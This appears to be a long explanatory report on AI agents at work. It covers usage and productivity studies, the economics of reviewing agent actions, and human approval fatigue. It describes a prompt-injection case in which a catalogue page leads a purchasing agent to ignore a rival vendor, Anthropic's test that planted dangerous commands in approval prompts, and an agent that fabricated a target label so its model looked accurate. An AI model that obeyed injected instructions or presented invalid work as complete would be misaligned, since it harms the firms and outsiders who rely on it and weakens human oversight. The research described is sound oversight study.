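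More than a tenth of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. At OpenAI, the heaviest 1 percent of daily users regularly had agents working for a combined total of more than 60 hours in a single day. One person cannot watch that much work in a day, so these users must have relied on checking results or done no checking at all.

The paper's largest numbers are for token output. By June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role was generating 13 times as many tokens a month as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Johnston and colleagues measured use, not productivity. A contract that an agent drafts five times uses roughly five times as many tokens as one it gets right the first time, but the firm still ends up with one contract. Everyone on the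 paper worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors from universities.

### Finished work that is wrong

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what people do while an agent works for them, though with only 20 participants. Designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists thought aloud while using the same agent on the same task. They had 30 minutes for the task, which a large software company had used to assess applicants for data science jobs.

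The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants were told that the data did not include who had left, so they had to find a reasonable substitute and be clear about what it could show. Left to itself, the agent tended to invent the missing information from the same data it then used to make predictions. For instance, it might label everyone who works long hours as likely to leave, and then find that long hours predict leaving. The resulting model appears more than 90 percent accurate, but that figure does not measure how well it predicts who leaves.

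Of the 20 participants, 15 submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and they understood their work better but completed less of it.

Trust in the agent made little difference to quality. Participants who trusted it more felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their results were no better. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how much they delegated. A firm that surveys its staff about their use of agents may therefore learn little about how carefully they check the agents' work.

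Ma and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses. They chose a task that was likely to produce this error, and the half-hour limit forced people to choose between finishing and checking, whereas job applicants had several days. Participants also decided how much to delegate, and the novices, who delegated more, might have made serious mistakes even without an agent. The study does show how an invalid result can look complete to the person who submits it, which the usage figures from Perplexity and OpenAI would not reveal.

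### Work that an employer would accept

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI had its staff judge whether agents could do their jobs. Epoch gave models tasks that it does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong and colleagues consider these tasks closer to real work than most benchmarks because a model has to gather context and use tools. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

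Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models it tested met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The scores give credit for each part that a model gets right, so an average of 65 percent, as in October, does not mean that a firm could use two-thirds of the results. An employer needs the whole result to be usable, and a report with good charts, correct sources and clear prose can still miss the main finding. Someone has to understand the analysis well enough to notice, which may take much of the time that the agent saved.

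Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards, and it graded the work itself. Other firms may accept less.

Results were similar on a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an agent's work on freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis, with work that a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects. The best agent at the benchmark's launch had managed 2.5 percent. The rate was rising quickly, and newer models have since appeared, but Claude Fable 5's work still fell short of the professional's on most projects.

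### Why developers' time savings became hard to measure

Critics of AI tools often cite a trial in which the tools made people slower. METR ran it between February and June 2025 with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed their planned tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

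That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time they save.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had begun to use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. The confidence intervals were wide, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the original group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new group.

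METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who disliked the conditions. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain.

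The developers' refusal suggests that they found agents useful, but it does not show how much time agents saved them, since the first group had been sure of a benefit that did not exist. METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly based on its conversations with participants, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

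Agents also made the time measurements less reliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some ran several agents at once, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of the finished work, or the amount of documentation and tests, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, the times with and without AI were not for equivalent work.

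### Four measures of the gain

Productivity can mean time per task, output per worker, accepted work or value after correction, and these figures can differ widely for the same agent. Suppose an accounts clerk takes 12 minutes to resolve an invoice discrepancy by hand and completes 40 in an eight-hour day, all correctly. With an agent, the clerk spends 4 minutes on each. The firm receives 80 a day, of which the agent gets 68 right and 12 wrong. The clerk later spends 30 minutes correcting each mistake.

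| Measure | By hand | With the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task: the clerk's minutes per invoice, before repairs | 12 | 4 | −67% |
| Output per worker: invoices processed in a day | 40 | 80 | +100% |
| Accepted work: invoices that are right the first time | 40 | 68 | +70% |
| Value after correction: correct invoices per eight hours of work, including repairs | 40 | About 56 | +41% |

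METR measured time per task, while Yang and colleagues estimated it. Alibaba measured the length of a chat from beginning to end. That matters to the customer, but it differs from the worker's time because a worker handles several chats at once and also has to supervise the agent.

Output per worker rises only if people use the time they save to complete more work. In the example, the clerk could process 120 invoices a day, but only 80 arrive. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment in which an AI tool saved office workers time, especially on email, with little evidence that they took on more or different tasks. They also cite research in which large gains on individual tasks led to smaller gains in finished products, because later steps still depended on people. OpenAI's token counts can't substitute for output per worker, because they include whatever users throw away.

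Whether work counts as accepted depends on who judges it. Epoch's graders and the evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compared results with professional work. For Perplexity, work counted as accepted if the user didn't complain in their next message. The participants who submitted a flawed model of employee departures had accepted it themselves.

Value after correction also depends on the time and money spent finding and repairing mistakes, and on the harm from those that nobody can repair. None of these studies measured all of this, but Alibaba's data allow a rough estimate for repeat contacts. In the hourly analysis, routine chats became about 13 percent shorter, saving about 60 seconds on an average chat of 462 seconds. If each additional repeat contact led to another chat of average length, the 2.5-point increase would add about 12 seconds per original chat, offsetting a fifth of the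 time saved. The estimate leaves out any business that Taobao lost because customers were less satisfied.

The result depends heavily on how long mistakes take to repair. In the example, the clerk's agent makes 12 mistakes a day. If each took more than about 53 minutes to repair, the clerk would be better off doing all 80 invoices by hand.

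## How much review pays, for the firm and for everyone else

In the last example, the clerk's agent got 12 of 80 invoices wrong, and each mistake took 30 minutes to correct. The firm therefore spends an average of 12/80 × 30 = 4.5 minutes on corrections for each invoice that nobody reviews. If the clerk could catch every mistake by reviewing each invoice before the agent acted, the review would save time if it added three minutes per invoice, but not if it added six.

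### Reviewing one action

Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one action and *h* the expected harm from not reviewing it, which is the probability of a mistake times the cost of that mistake. If the reviewer catches every mistake and no mistake affects another, review pays when *h* is greater than *c*.

Even a reliable agent can need review if its mistakes are expensive enough. Suppose each review costs €1 of the clerk's time. If the agent gets one supplier email in 100 wrong and each mistake costs €30 to fix, *h* is €0.30 and the clerk should let the agent send emails without review. If the agent sends only one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account but each mistake costs the firm €5,040, *h* is €5.04 and the clerk should review every payment.

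A clerk who catches only a share *r* of the mistakes gets less benefit for the same effort, so review is worthwhile only when *r* × *h* exceeds *c*. The examples below assume the clerk catches every mistake, so they overstate the value of review.

### When one mistake leads to others

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) imagine a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's catalogue page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and orders at 20 percent above the market price forty times before the monthly review. They point out that a clerk who misread one page would place one bad order.

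They add this kind of spread to the review decision. Let *a* be the agent's autonomy, the share of its actions that nobody reviews, and let *b* be the strength of spread. The expected cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *ba*).

The first part is the cost of reviewing some of the actions, and the second is the harm from the rest. The factor (1 + *ba*) means that each unreviewed action does more harm as more of the surrounding work goes unreviewed. If *b* is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier rule, and the firm should review either everything or nothing.

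With spread, the best choice can lie in between. Leaving one more action unreviewed saves *c* and adds *h*(1 + 2*ba*) of harm. These are equal when

*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*bh*),

which gives the lowest cost as long as the result is between 0 and 1. For a review cost of €1, an expected harm of €0.30 and a spread of 1.5, the best autonomy is 0.7/0.9, or 78 percent.

| Autonomy (*a*) | Review cost | Harm | Total per action |
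|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €1.00 | €0.00 | €1.00 |
| 25% | €0.75 | €0.10 | €0.85 |
| 50% | €0.50 | €0.26 | €0.76 |
| 78% | €0.22 | €0.51 | €0.73 |
| 100% | €0.00 | €0.75 | €0.75 |

A review costs €1, but the last action to go unreviewed adds €1.20 of harm because it also makes the other unreviewed actions worse. A firm that compared the cost of a review with the average harm of an unreviewed action, €0.75, would review nothing here.

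The cost curve is very flat near its lowest point. Any level of autonomy from 56 to 100 percent costs at most €0.75 per action, about 3 percent more than the minimum. On 1,000 actions a month, the best amount of review saves the firm €272 compared with reviewing everything, but only €22 compared with reviewing nothing. A firm that believed these numbers would have little financial reason to keep its last reviewers.

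The firm would have more reason to review if it doubted its estimate of *h*. If the true figure were €0.60, going without review would cost €1.50 per action, while full review would still cost €1. The firm knows how much money it would waste by reviewing too much, but the cost of reviewing too little depends on *h*, which it may have guessed.

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that whenever expected harm is below the review cost, some autonomy pays but full autonomy does not. Their formula supports this only if *h* is also above *c*/(1 + 2*b*), which is €0.25 in the example. Below that, skipping review entirely is cheapest. They also say the agent with 78 percent autonomy has an expected harm of a third of the review cost, but a third would give 67 percent. An agent with an expected harm of €0.80 should act alone only 8 percent of the time, which saves less than 1 percent compared with full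 review.

They present the formula as a conceptual model and say that nobody has measured harm per unreviewed action, or its spread, in a real deployment. A firm can use the formula to see what it would need to know, but can't yet use it to work out how much to review.

### Choosing which actions to review

A single average also hides large differences between actions, so Darapaneni and colleagues recommend setting a separate level of autonomy for each class of action. Some classes would have no autonomy whatever the cost, such as decisions with legal effects on a person where EU data protection law requires human involvement. For the other classes, the number of available reviewers limits how many actions can be reviewed.

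Suppose that errors do not spread and that 1,000 actions have an average expected harm of €0.30, as before. Of these, 900 are routine, with an expected harm of €0.05 each, and 100 are consequential, at €2.55 each. Reviewing everything costs €1,000 and reviewing nothing costs €300. If the clerk reviews only the 100 consequential actions, the total cost is €145, made up of €100 for review and €45 of remaining harm. This is about half the cost of reviewing nothing, whereas choosing the best overall share of actions to review saved only 3 percent in the previous example. But the clerk has to recognise the consequential actions in advance, and an instruction hidden in a catalogue page makes a dangerous order look routine.

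Darapaneni and colleagues also suggest a spending limit, based on a result about computer security by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Under Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, the best investment in protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the loss it protects against. For agents, this would cap spending on review and other controls at roughly a third of expected harm. But the cap contradicts the simple rule for one action. If an unreviewed action has an expected harm of €1.10, a perfect review for €1 is worth buying, although it costs 91 percent of the expected harm. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional euro buys much less protection than the last, which need not be true of reviewing one more action.

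### Whether errors spread, and when to take over

The case for reviewing a fixed share of similar actions depends on errors spreading from one action to later ones. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) looked for such spread in records of coding agents' sessions and in runs of a benchmark with conflicting goals. In both, a statistical model predicted later errors better when it took earlier ones into account. Spreading errors would produce this pattern, but so would difficult jobs that cause errors throughout. The comparison adjusted for some differences between jobs but could not rule out the second explanation. The coding test also included only 52 errors.

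Earlier experiments that Yan and colleagues cite gave mixed results. In one, planting mistakes in a model's previous steps made its later steps less accurate, except in versions of the models that reasoned before answering. In another, false statements faded as they passed along a chain of agents. *b* may therefore be high for one system and close to zero for another.

Yan and colleagues then simulated a project that either a person or an AI could run. Each error made further errors more likely, and human checking weakened this effect. Human control cost more than AI control. They used a learning algorithm to decide when to switch between the two and how thoroughly the person should check.

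When the researchers raised the fixed cost of human control from 75 to 125 percent of its normal level, people were in charge much less of the time and errors increased.

| Who was in charge at the start | Human share of the time, low to high cost | Average errors, low to high cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 76.0% to 13.7% | 5.05 to 6.20 |
| Human | 99.6% to 19.1% | 4.93 to 6.13 |

People also checked more thoroughly while they were in charge, but this did not make up for the lost hours. The review formula gives a similar result. With the same harm and spread as before, raising the cost of a review from €0.75 to €1.25 reduces the best share of actions to review from half to none.

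Neither result is evidence that costly reviewers cause errors in real firms, because both models assume that review prevents harm. The simulation is more useful as a guide to when people should take over. Its algorithm called for a human takeover after a cluster of errors and returned control to the AI after a quiet period. In simulations that started with the AI in charge, this closed about 93 percent of the gap between never taking over and a benchmark given the simulated risks. A firm may therefore do better to vary its review with an agent's recent record than to keep *a* fixed, if it notices errors promptly, as the simulation assumes.

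### When other people bear the harm

In the purchasing example, the manufacturer overpays, the rival vendor loses sales, and a faulty product could injure workers. Neither the rival vendor nor the workers agreed to let the agent place orders. Harm to people outside the firm that deployed the agent is called external harm. Some of it is only a transfer, since the rival's lost sales go to the other vendor, but an injury is a net loss to society.

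The review formula shows how external harm changes the decision. Suppose an unreviewed action causes €0.60 of expected harm, half borne by the firm and half by outsiders. A review still costs €1 and the spread is still 1.5. The firm considers only its own €0.30, so it again chooses 78 percent autonomy. If it counted the full €0.60, it would choose (1 − 0.6)/(2 × 1.5 × 0.6), or 22 percent.

| Cost per action | The firm's choice (78% autonomy) | The best choice for everyone (22%) |
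|---|---|---|
| Review and harm to the firm | €0.73 | €0.87 |
| Harm to others | €0.51 | €0.09 |
| Total, before rounding the parts | €1.23 | €0.96 |

Checking every action would cost the firm and everyone else €1 in total, which is less than the firm's choice costs them. Cutting autonomy from 78 to 22 percent would cost the firm €0.14 per action and save other people €0.42. The firm gets none of that saving, so it has no financial reason to change unless something, such as liability, makes it pay for the harm.

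This example assumes that review affects only mistakes. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a whole sector, where verification also affects wages. In that model, buying more verification than owners choose may or may not leave society better off. Shifting a little of the owners' spending from AI capacity to verification does leave society better off, because the agents then divert less of their capacity from useful work. A firm's spending on review relative to its spending on agents is therefore more informative, in this model, than its spending on review alone.

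### When the worker and the firm want different things

A similar conflict can arise inside the firm. A clerk who lets an agent do the work saves effort, while the firm bears most of the losses from mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how carefully to check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

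Under the paper's default values, the worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent. The worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure, while the firm gains 14 or loses 12. The worker's effort counts in full against the worker's payoff, but only 30 percent of it counts against the firm's. Suppose doing the task takes 2.5 points of effort, and the worker is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking is not worth the trouble.

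| | By hand | Delegated without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% |
| Worker's expected points | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Firm's expected points | 6.75 | 4.9 |

The worker delegates and the firm loses 1.85 points. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. The worker knows exactly how reliable the AI is and is not being careless by their own standards. A worker who believed the AI succeeded only 55 percent of the time would expect 1.7 points from delegating and would do the task by hand instead. But in the model, workers who underestimate AI also delegate less when delegating would benefit the firm.

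A better AI can make over-delegation worse. Suppose a faster worker is equally poor at checking and needs only one point of effort to do the task. This worker expects 3.5 points from doing it by hand and 3.1 from delegating, so they do it themselves, and the firm gets 7.2 points. If the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent, the worker expects 3.8 points from delegating and switches. The firm's expected points then fall to 6.2, because the improved AI still does the task less well than the worker did.

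The switch is sudden because, in the model, a worker who gains from delegating one such task gains equally from delegating all of them. When Huang and colleagues tried a version in which each additional task a worker delegates benefits them less, the change was gradual, but over-delegation remained. Workers who are good at finding errors, by contrast, delegate and check, and the firm gains from giving them AI. A small improvement in checking skill can still hurt the firm if it leads a worker to delegate before they check well enough to protect it.

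Huang and colleagues show how a firm could fill in the model with real data, using records of one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on every diagnosis in 44.7 percent of cases when working alone. With AI, the clinician did so in 39.5 percent of cases and took about a third less time. That looks like over-delegation, but the difference is only two cases out of 38 (17 correct alone and 15 with AI). The researchers describe the exercise as a way to estimate the model's inputs, not as a test of its claims.

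One possible remedy is to pay workers for checking, where the firm can observe it. In the model, more workers then check what they delegate, and the firm loses in fewer cases. Rewarding only the number of finished invoices has the opposite effect.

### Two costs and four kinds of work

These models take the cost of review as given. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) ask how that cost will change across the economy as AI improves. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

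They give every task two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as these grow. The cost to verify is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time until the result shows whether the work was right, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment only after years. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, even if the expert reads the proposal in an hour, because somebody remains responsible until the outcome is known.

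A firm automates a task if automation costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than its budget for checking. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The zone names in the table are from the paper, while the examples are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching invoices to orders |
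| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Choosing a supplier for the next ten years |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a machine in the warehouse |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Rebuilding trust after a long dispute |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom two rows to the top two, but it does not make them easier for people to verify. Suppose people can afford to verify half of all tasks, and these are also the easiest to automate. When AI can cheaply do 40 percent of tasks, people can verify all of its work. In the model, doubling computing power doubles that share to 80 percent. People can still verify only 50 percent, so 30 percent of all tasks are in the runaway risk zone.

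### Where future reviewers come from

Catalini and colleagues argue that automation also makes verification more expensive by reducing the supply of experienced people. In their model, people build experience by doing routine work or practising in simulations, and lose it at a steady rate. Their long-run level of experience is the total time they spend on both, divided by the rate of loss. If automation halves the routine work and nobody practises in simulations, experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles.

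They call this the "missing junior loop". They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where people used AI mainly to replace work. This supports the claim that firms hire fewer beginners, but it is too early to know whether firms will have worse reviewers in ten years.

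Experienced reviewers face a related problem, which the paper calls the "codifier's curse". Their corrections keep an agent's current work accurate, but developers can also use them to train its successor, which reduces the future need for these reviewers.

The prediction that reviewers become scarcer depends on what counts as practice. The equation for experience includes routine work and simulations but not time spent reviewing, so in the model a clerk who checks an agent's invoices for ten years learns nothing from them. If people learn from reviewing, experience would fall more slowly. The prediction also depends on wages, which the core model keeps fixed. A later extension lets experts' pay rise faster than their experience. When it does, less experienced reviewers cost less per check, so a loss of experience lowers the cost to verify instead of raising it.

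### Why a firm might deploy work it cannot verify

A firm could leave tasks in the runaway risk zone to people, but Catalini and colleagues argue that it often won't, because it weighs the cost of verification against only the part of the harm it expects to pay for. In their model, the firm chooses the verification budget that minimises the sum of its spending on verification and its own share of the harm from unverified work. As that share approaches zero, so does the firm's incentive to verify, and the budget falls to the lowest feasible level. The firm in the earlier example chose 78 percent autonomy by the same calculation.

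They add that a firm that verifies produces tools and knowledge its competitors can use for free, which is another reason to leave verification to others. Unverified work can also look good for a long time. One of their examples is software that passes all its tests but contains a hidden vulnerability. The firm saves money immediately, but the harm may not occur until years later.

In the same model, a firm that deploys more agents chooses a larger verification budget because it has more to lose from their mistakes. It chooses a smaller one if its agents are better at following its intentions.

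### What the model derives and what it assumes

Catalini and colleagues prove that as computing power grows, the share of tasks worth automating rises until it includes every task. They also prove that the share people can both automate and verify cannot exceed the share they can verify. Two further results are that long-run experience falls as routine work declines, unless people practise more, and that larger budgets, more practice and faster feedback each expand what people can verify. Each proof takes only a few lines because the results follow almost directly from the definitions.

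The paper's conclusions depend mostly on its assumptions. It assumes that computing power keeps growing, that human verification does not benefit from this growth in the same way, that automation reduces hands-on work, and that firms deploy AI wherever it is cheap enough. The core model also fixes wages and verification budgets in advance instead of letting supply and demand determine them. The paper only sketches its analysis of firms' incentives and leaves the full formal treatment to a later version.

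Catalini and colleagues do not estimate the two cost curves from data either. They show how a gap between what AI can do and what people can verify would arise and why a firm might ignore it. Their proofs cannot establish that the gap is bound to widen, because that is a forecast about costs.

### If checking gets cheaper too

That forecast fails if AI reduces the cost of checking as fast as it reduces the cost of doing the work. In the review formula, cutting the cost of a review from €1 to €0.50 raises the best share of reviewed actions from 22 to 78 percent and lowers the firm's cost per action from €0.73 to €0.48. Cheaper reviews also reduce the conflict with outsiders. In the example of external harm, they shrink the gap between the total cost of the firm's choice and that of the best choice for everyone from €0.28 to €0.07 per action. A firm that invests in better checking could therefore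 have more control and lower costs.

Part of this is plausible even on Catalini and colleagues' account. They say some work, such as a mathematical proof, is easy to verify however hard it was to produce. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, it should get easier as the tools improve. Much office work may fit that description. For example, once someone has connected the records, software can compare an invoice with an order and a delivery note at almost no cost.

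Catalini and colleagues also consider using AI to check AI, the cost of which falls as computing power grows, just as the cost of automation does. They warn that a checker similar to the agent may miss the same mistakes, so a firm would report more verified work without catching them. This risk is serious, but they assume its size by setting a penalty for shared errors well above one. A checker that uses different evidence, such as a warehouse count, need not share the agent's errors.

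Automatic checking also uses resources. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports one run of a system that improves its own instructions and then tests them on a hundred cases. Working out the improvement took about 15,000 tokens and testing it about 45 million, roughly 3,000 times as many. But the whole cycle took 14 minutes and used computing rather than people's time, which is the scarce resource in Catalini and colleagues' model.

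*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that better AI will not close the gap by itself, because one person can generate many plausible scientific results while somebody has to verify each one separately. The argument is strong for complex scientific claims, which are hard to check in parallel, but weaker for invoices, because the same program can check a thousand of them.

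Even with perfect automatic checking, someone must still decide what the right result would be. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates this decision from verification and argues that human effort still grows with the amount of new work, because people can know that an output is wrong without knowing what they wanted instead. In the invoice case, software can confirm that the agent reduced the bill to match the order for 100 cartons, but it cannot account for 20 more that a colleague ordered by phone unless someone recorded the call.

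## Why human approval of agent actions weakens with use

The examples so far assumed that a reviewer catches a constant share of mistakes, *r*, usually 100 percent. But a clerk who approves agent actions all day will probably catch fewer mistakes over time, partly because nearly all the actions are fine.

### How approval becomes a habit

Suppose the invoice agent shows the clerk 50 approval prompts a day, one before every email, ledger change and payment, and one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action. The clerk then sees a harmful one about every 20 working days. At first the clerk opens the invoice and the order behind each prompt, which takes a minute, and finds nothing wrong. After a week the clerk reads only the amounts, and after a month clicks "approve" as soon as the box appears. Skipping the check almost never has consequences, so nothing corrects the habit, and the prompt for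 a harmful payment looks like the others.

This is usually called approval fatigue, although tiredness is only part of it. Reading every prompt carefully would take 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, for each harmful action, and a clerk with other work may reasonably decide that this is too much. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, adds to the problem. Every approval prompt contains a suggestion, because the agent has already chosen the action.

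The pattern is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 that found few people read or understood the permission screens of apps they were installing, and that people readily accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. With agents, the prompt also may not contain the information needed to judge the action. For example, a prompt can show the account number for a €5,040 payment, but the clerk has to open the supplier's file to know whether the number is right.

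More prompts can therefore give less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. A person can read all five, but may be clicking automatically by the three-hundredth of 500. The paper's results come from a model of a tiring reviewer, not from tests on people, so a firm cannot use them to work out how many prompts are too many.

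Many users eventually turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had chosen a mode that approves everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

### Losing the skill to review

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work in industrial plants and leaves operators to watch the machinery and step in when it fails. Stepping in requires skill and a feel for what the plant is doing, which operators used to get from the routine work. As the automation improves, they get less practice, and the failures left for them are the unusual ones.

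In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and summarise the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument starts with the user, who wants to get a job done but must also judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, actions and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on quick signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation or a passed test. The agent also does the hands-on work that would have kept the user's knowledge fresh. A clerk who has spent a year only approving invoices may no longer remember which suppliers deliver in two batches, and so may not notice when the agent treats half a delivery as a shortage.

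Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, models will produce more of it, making careful review even less likely.

This position paper presents no new measurements. Its argument about overreliance and lost practice draws on decades of research into older automation, but much of the evidence about agents consists of interviews and users' own accounts. A brain-imaging study it cites looked at people writing essays with a chatbot. Practice can also improve reviewing, at least in the short term. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw coding agents whose work contained defects that produced no error message. They resolved 27.8 percent of these cases in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second.

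A better agent can reduce harm despite Bainbridge's irony. If an agent makes half as many mistakes as before and its reviewer, who used to catch 14 percent of them, now catches none, fewer mistakes get through. But the review no longer adds any protection, so a firm that still relies on it is less protected than it thinks.

### What Claude Code users approve

The largest set of figures on approval comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of prompts for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes.

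Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click without reading. The number alone does not establish this, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests if 99 percent were harmless. The rejected plans do not prove greater care either, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. They do show that users readily intervene when they have an opinion about the question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and it lists reviewing plans before execution among the alternatives to a simple yes or no.

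Users' settings are stronger evidence that people stop reading approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

### A test with planted commands

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

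Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Testers missed about 83 percent of the commands even early on, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have formed a habit of quick approval in earlier work, or they may not have recognised the danger.

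The 13.6 percent figure is a poor estimate of what a careful engineer would catch on a company's live database. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose if a command destroyed the test environment. The commands did not arise from the work, and Anthropic was studying its own product just before making it the default. But a study of more than 100 developers, cited in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), also found a low detection rate, with 94 percent failing to notice harmful code that an agent had inserted.

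People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these and spent about eight seconds per decision.

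Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts contained a reason to say no, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a stream of technical ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most, but both results fit the idea that rare dangers and unreadable prompts weaken review. Yan's participants may also have been happy with some actions that count as overreach, since 30 of the 34 who were asked to approve each action individually let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

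### When weak review is still worth its cost

By the earlier rule, review is worthwhile only when *r* times the expected harm exceeds the cost of the review. If reviewers catch 13.6 percent of harmful actions, the expected harm must be more than about 7.4 times that cost (1/0.136).

| Share of harmful actions caught | Expected harm at which a €1 review starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 100% (perfect reviewer) | €1.00 |
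| 59.6% (Yan's participants who approved every action) | €1.68 |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | €5.88 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers overall) | €7.35 |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | €20.00 |

In the earlier example of payments with an expected harm of €5.04, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of harmful payments prevents only €0.69 of that harm. A €1 review is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches at least one harmful payment in five.

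If a quick click takes only ten cents' worth of time, the threshold at 13.6 percent falls to about €0.74, and even poor review of payments is worth its cost. The firm loses most if it sets aside time for careful review and gives the agent more freedom because of it, but reviewers then click through without reading carefully.

### How developers decide what to approve

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

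Users save their attention for requests that look risky. In the survey, 76.6 percent checked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone was more willing to let an agent read something than change it. It also mattered whether the action fitted the task and whether the agent was working in an isolated environment.

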